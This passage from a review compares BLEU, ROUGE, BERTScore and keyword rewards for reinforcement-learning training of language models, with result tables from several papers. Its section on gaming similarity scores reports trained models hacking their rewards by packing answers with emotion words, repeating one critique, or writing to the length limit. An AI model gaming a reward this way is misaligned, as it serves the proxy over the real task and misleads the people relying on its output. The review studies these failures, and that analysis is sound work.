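Other rewards led to similar results. With five references per prompt, models trained with BERTScore and BLEU both reached 44.2, and one trained with a combination of BLEU and ROUGE-L reached 41.6. Adding the reward model to BLEU gave 43.9, slightly less than BLEU alone with the same references, although the combination had agreed better with users. These are probably single runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. Training with BLEU gave a score 0.7 points higher with 1,000 prompts than with 5,000.

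### Less favourable results

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, repeated the comparison with 10,000 prompts and references from GPT-4o mini. Their scores are averages over five benchmarks, so they are not comparable with those above.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
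| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Their own keyword reward | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

BLEU again improved the base models a great deal, but here it did clearly worse than both fine-tuning and the reward model. One likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues picked their prompts at random, which had lowered the BLEU-trained model's score by almost five points in the earlier experiment. They were also promoting a competing method and had no reason to tune BLEU's settings.

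The Llama result raises more doubt about BLEU as a reward, because this model could already follow instructions and training with BLEU made it slightly worse. Fine-tuning the same model on the references improved it, so the references were not the problem. Random rewards ruined the model, which shows that BLEU provided some useful information, but not enough to improve a model that was already good.

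In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether Facebook changed its name. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in one sentence. The version trained with BLEU wrote a long paragraph that wrongly began with "No", and the version trained with the reward model was also wrong. One example is weak evidence, but BLEU hardly penalises this kind of error.

The main practical argument for BLEU, its speed, is also weaker than it seems. Chang and colleagues calculated that BLEU can score an answer up to 48 times faster than the reward model, but most training time goes into writing the answers. Jiang and colleagues measured 122 seconds per training step with BLEU and 132 with a reward model, a saving of about 7%. BLEU also removes the need to develop a reward model, but good ones are freely available.

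In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested ROUGE-L and BERTScore as rewards for training chat versions of small Qwen models. The references were long answers, including forum answers from ELI5. Their own alternative, PrefBERT, is a small model trained on human ratings to compare an answer with a reference. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5, and four of the authors rated answers to 150 prompts on the same scale.

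| Training, 3B model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore reward | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

Using ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward did little to improve the 3B model. GPT-4's rating of a 1.5B model's answers fell from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and 2.47 with BERTScore. The raters found the answers generic and sometimes repetitive. For example, when asked to categorise some AI technologies, the models defined each one instead.

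The average human ratings may be unreliable, because PrefBERT's published overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three data sets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), which is impossible for an average. But the ratings by data set also suggest that training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward changed little.

Li and colleagues suspect that the signal from these two metrics was too weak, because the average reward barely rose during training. Poor references may be a better explanation. Fine-tuning on them produced by far the worst model, so they were probably worse than what the chat model could already write. Rewarding the model for resembling them would then make it worse, just as a metric misranks candidates that are better than the reference. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the base models were weak and had much to learn from their references.

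The same problem occurs with embedding metrics in a very different task. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal activations. Training on pairs of reconstructions chosen using BERTScore left BERTScore almost unchanged, and the reconstructions preserved slightly less of the text's gist and detail. Training with rewards based on an LLM judge preserved much more of both but lowered BERTScore.

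Researchers still use such rewards for free-form text. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses BERTScore's F1 as a reward for open-ended replies in character, a task where one reference covers few of the good answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the cosine similarity between one vector for the whole answer and one for the whole reference. It gives no reward below a minimum similarity, to avoid reinforcing noise among poor answers.

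A result can also look better than it is if the model is tested on the same metric it was trained on. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained three versions of a model to answer questions about speech, with ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L as the reward. Each version beat the other two on the metric it was trained on. The differences were under one point, and without human ratings nobody can tell which version was best.

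### How models game similarity scores

A model can game a similarity score simply by writing more. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to describe a person's emotions, rewarding it for naming the same emotions as the reference. Adding synonyms did not lower the score, and every extra word was another chance of a match, so the model produced long answers packed with emotion words. The researchers then added a length penalty, one version of which halves the score of an answer with twice as many emotion words as the reference.

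Switching from recall to F1 does not always stop a model from exploiting the reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques similar to human-written ones. With recall as the measure, the model wrote far too many critiques. With F1, it eventually learned to repeat the same critique, and the reward rose while the model's final judgements got worse. A language model computed the similarity, and the researchers had to instruct it to check for repetition.

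Chang and colleagues found little sign of gaming with BLEU. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B wrote shorter and less repetitive answers than the version fine-tuned for one pass. It began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references contained that word, so it can hardly have raised the BLEU score. The model trained with the reward model similarly tended to begin with "Sure!". BLEU is harder to inflate than recall because it measures precision and clips counts. The short runs may also help explain the result, since the repetition in the critique experiment appeared only late in training.

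Reward models can be easier to exploit than overlap metrics. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the reward model's scores rose with length, and within 60 steps the model trained on them was writing as much as the limit allowed. GPT-4 rated its 710-word answers above those of all the other trained models, but people rated them below the untrained model's. The benchmark results above may also be unreliable, because nearly all of them depend on LLM judges.

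The keyword reward of Jiang and colleagues shows how much the details of the matching rule matter. A language model picks out the important words in the reference, about 15% of the text. In the simplest version, the reward was the share of these keywords that appeared in the answer. The model responded with extremely wordy answers, and its benchmark average was only 17.8. The final version, which reached 31.1, compares the sequence of keywords in the answer with the sequence in the reference:

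reward = longest common subsequence / length of the longer sequence

Suppose the keywords are "medicine", "reduce" and "stroke". An answer that contains each word once, in that order, scores 3/3. One that contains that sequence of words three times scores 3/9, although the simple rule would give it a full score. Separate checks compare the answer's length and formatting with those of the reference.

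The choice of keywords also mattered. Picking the same number of keywords at random, or by a standard formula based on word frequency, lowered the average to about 27. This supports the old complaint that overlap metrics treat all words alike. But even with well-chosen keywords, the reward can miss an error. In the medicine example, the sentence without "not" contains all three keywords in the right order, so it would get the full reward for content.
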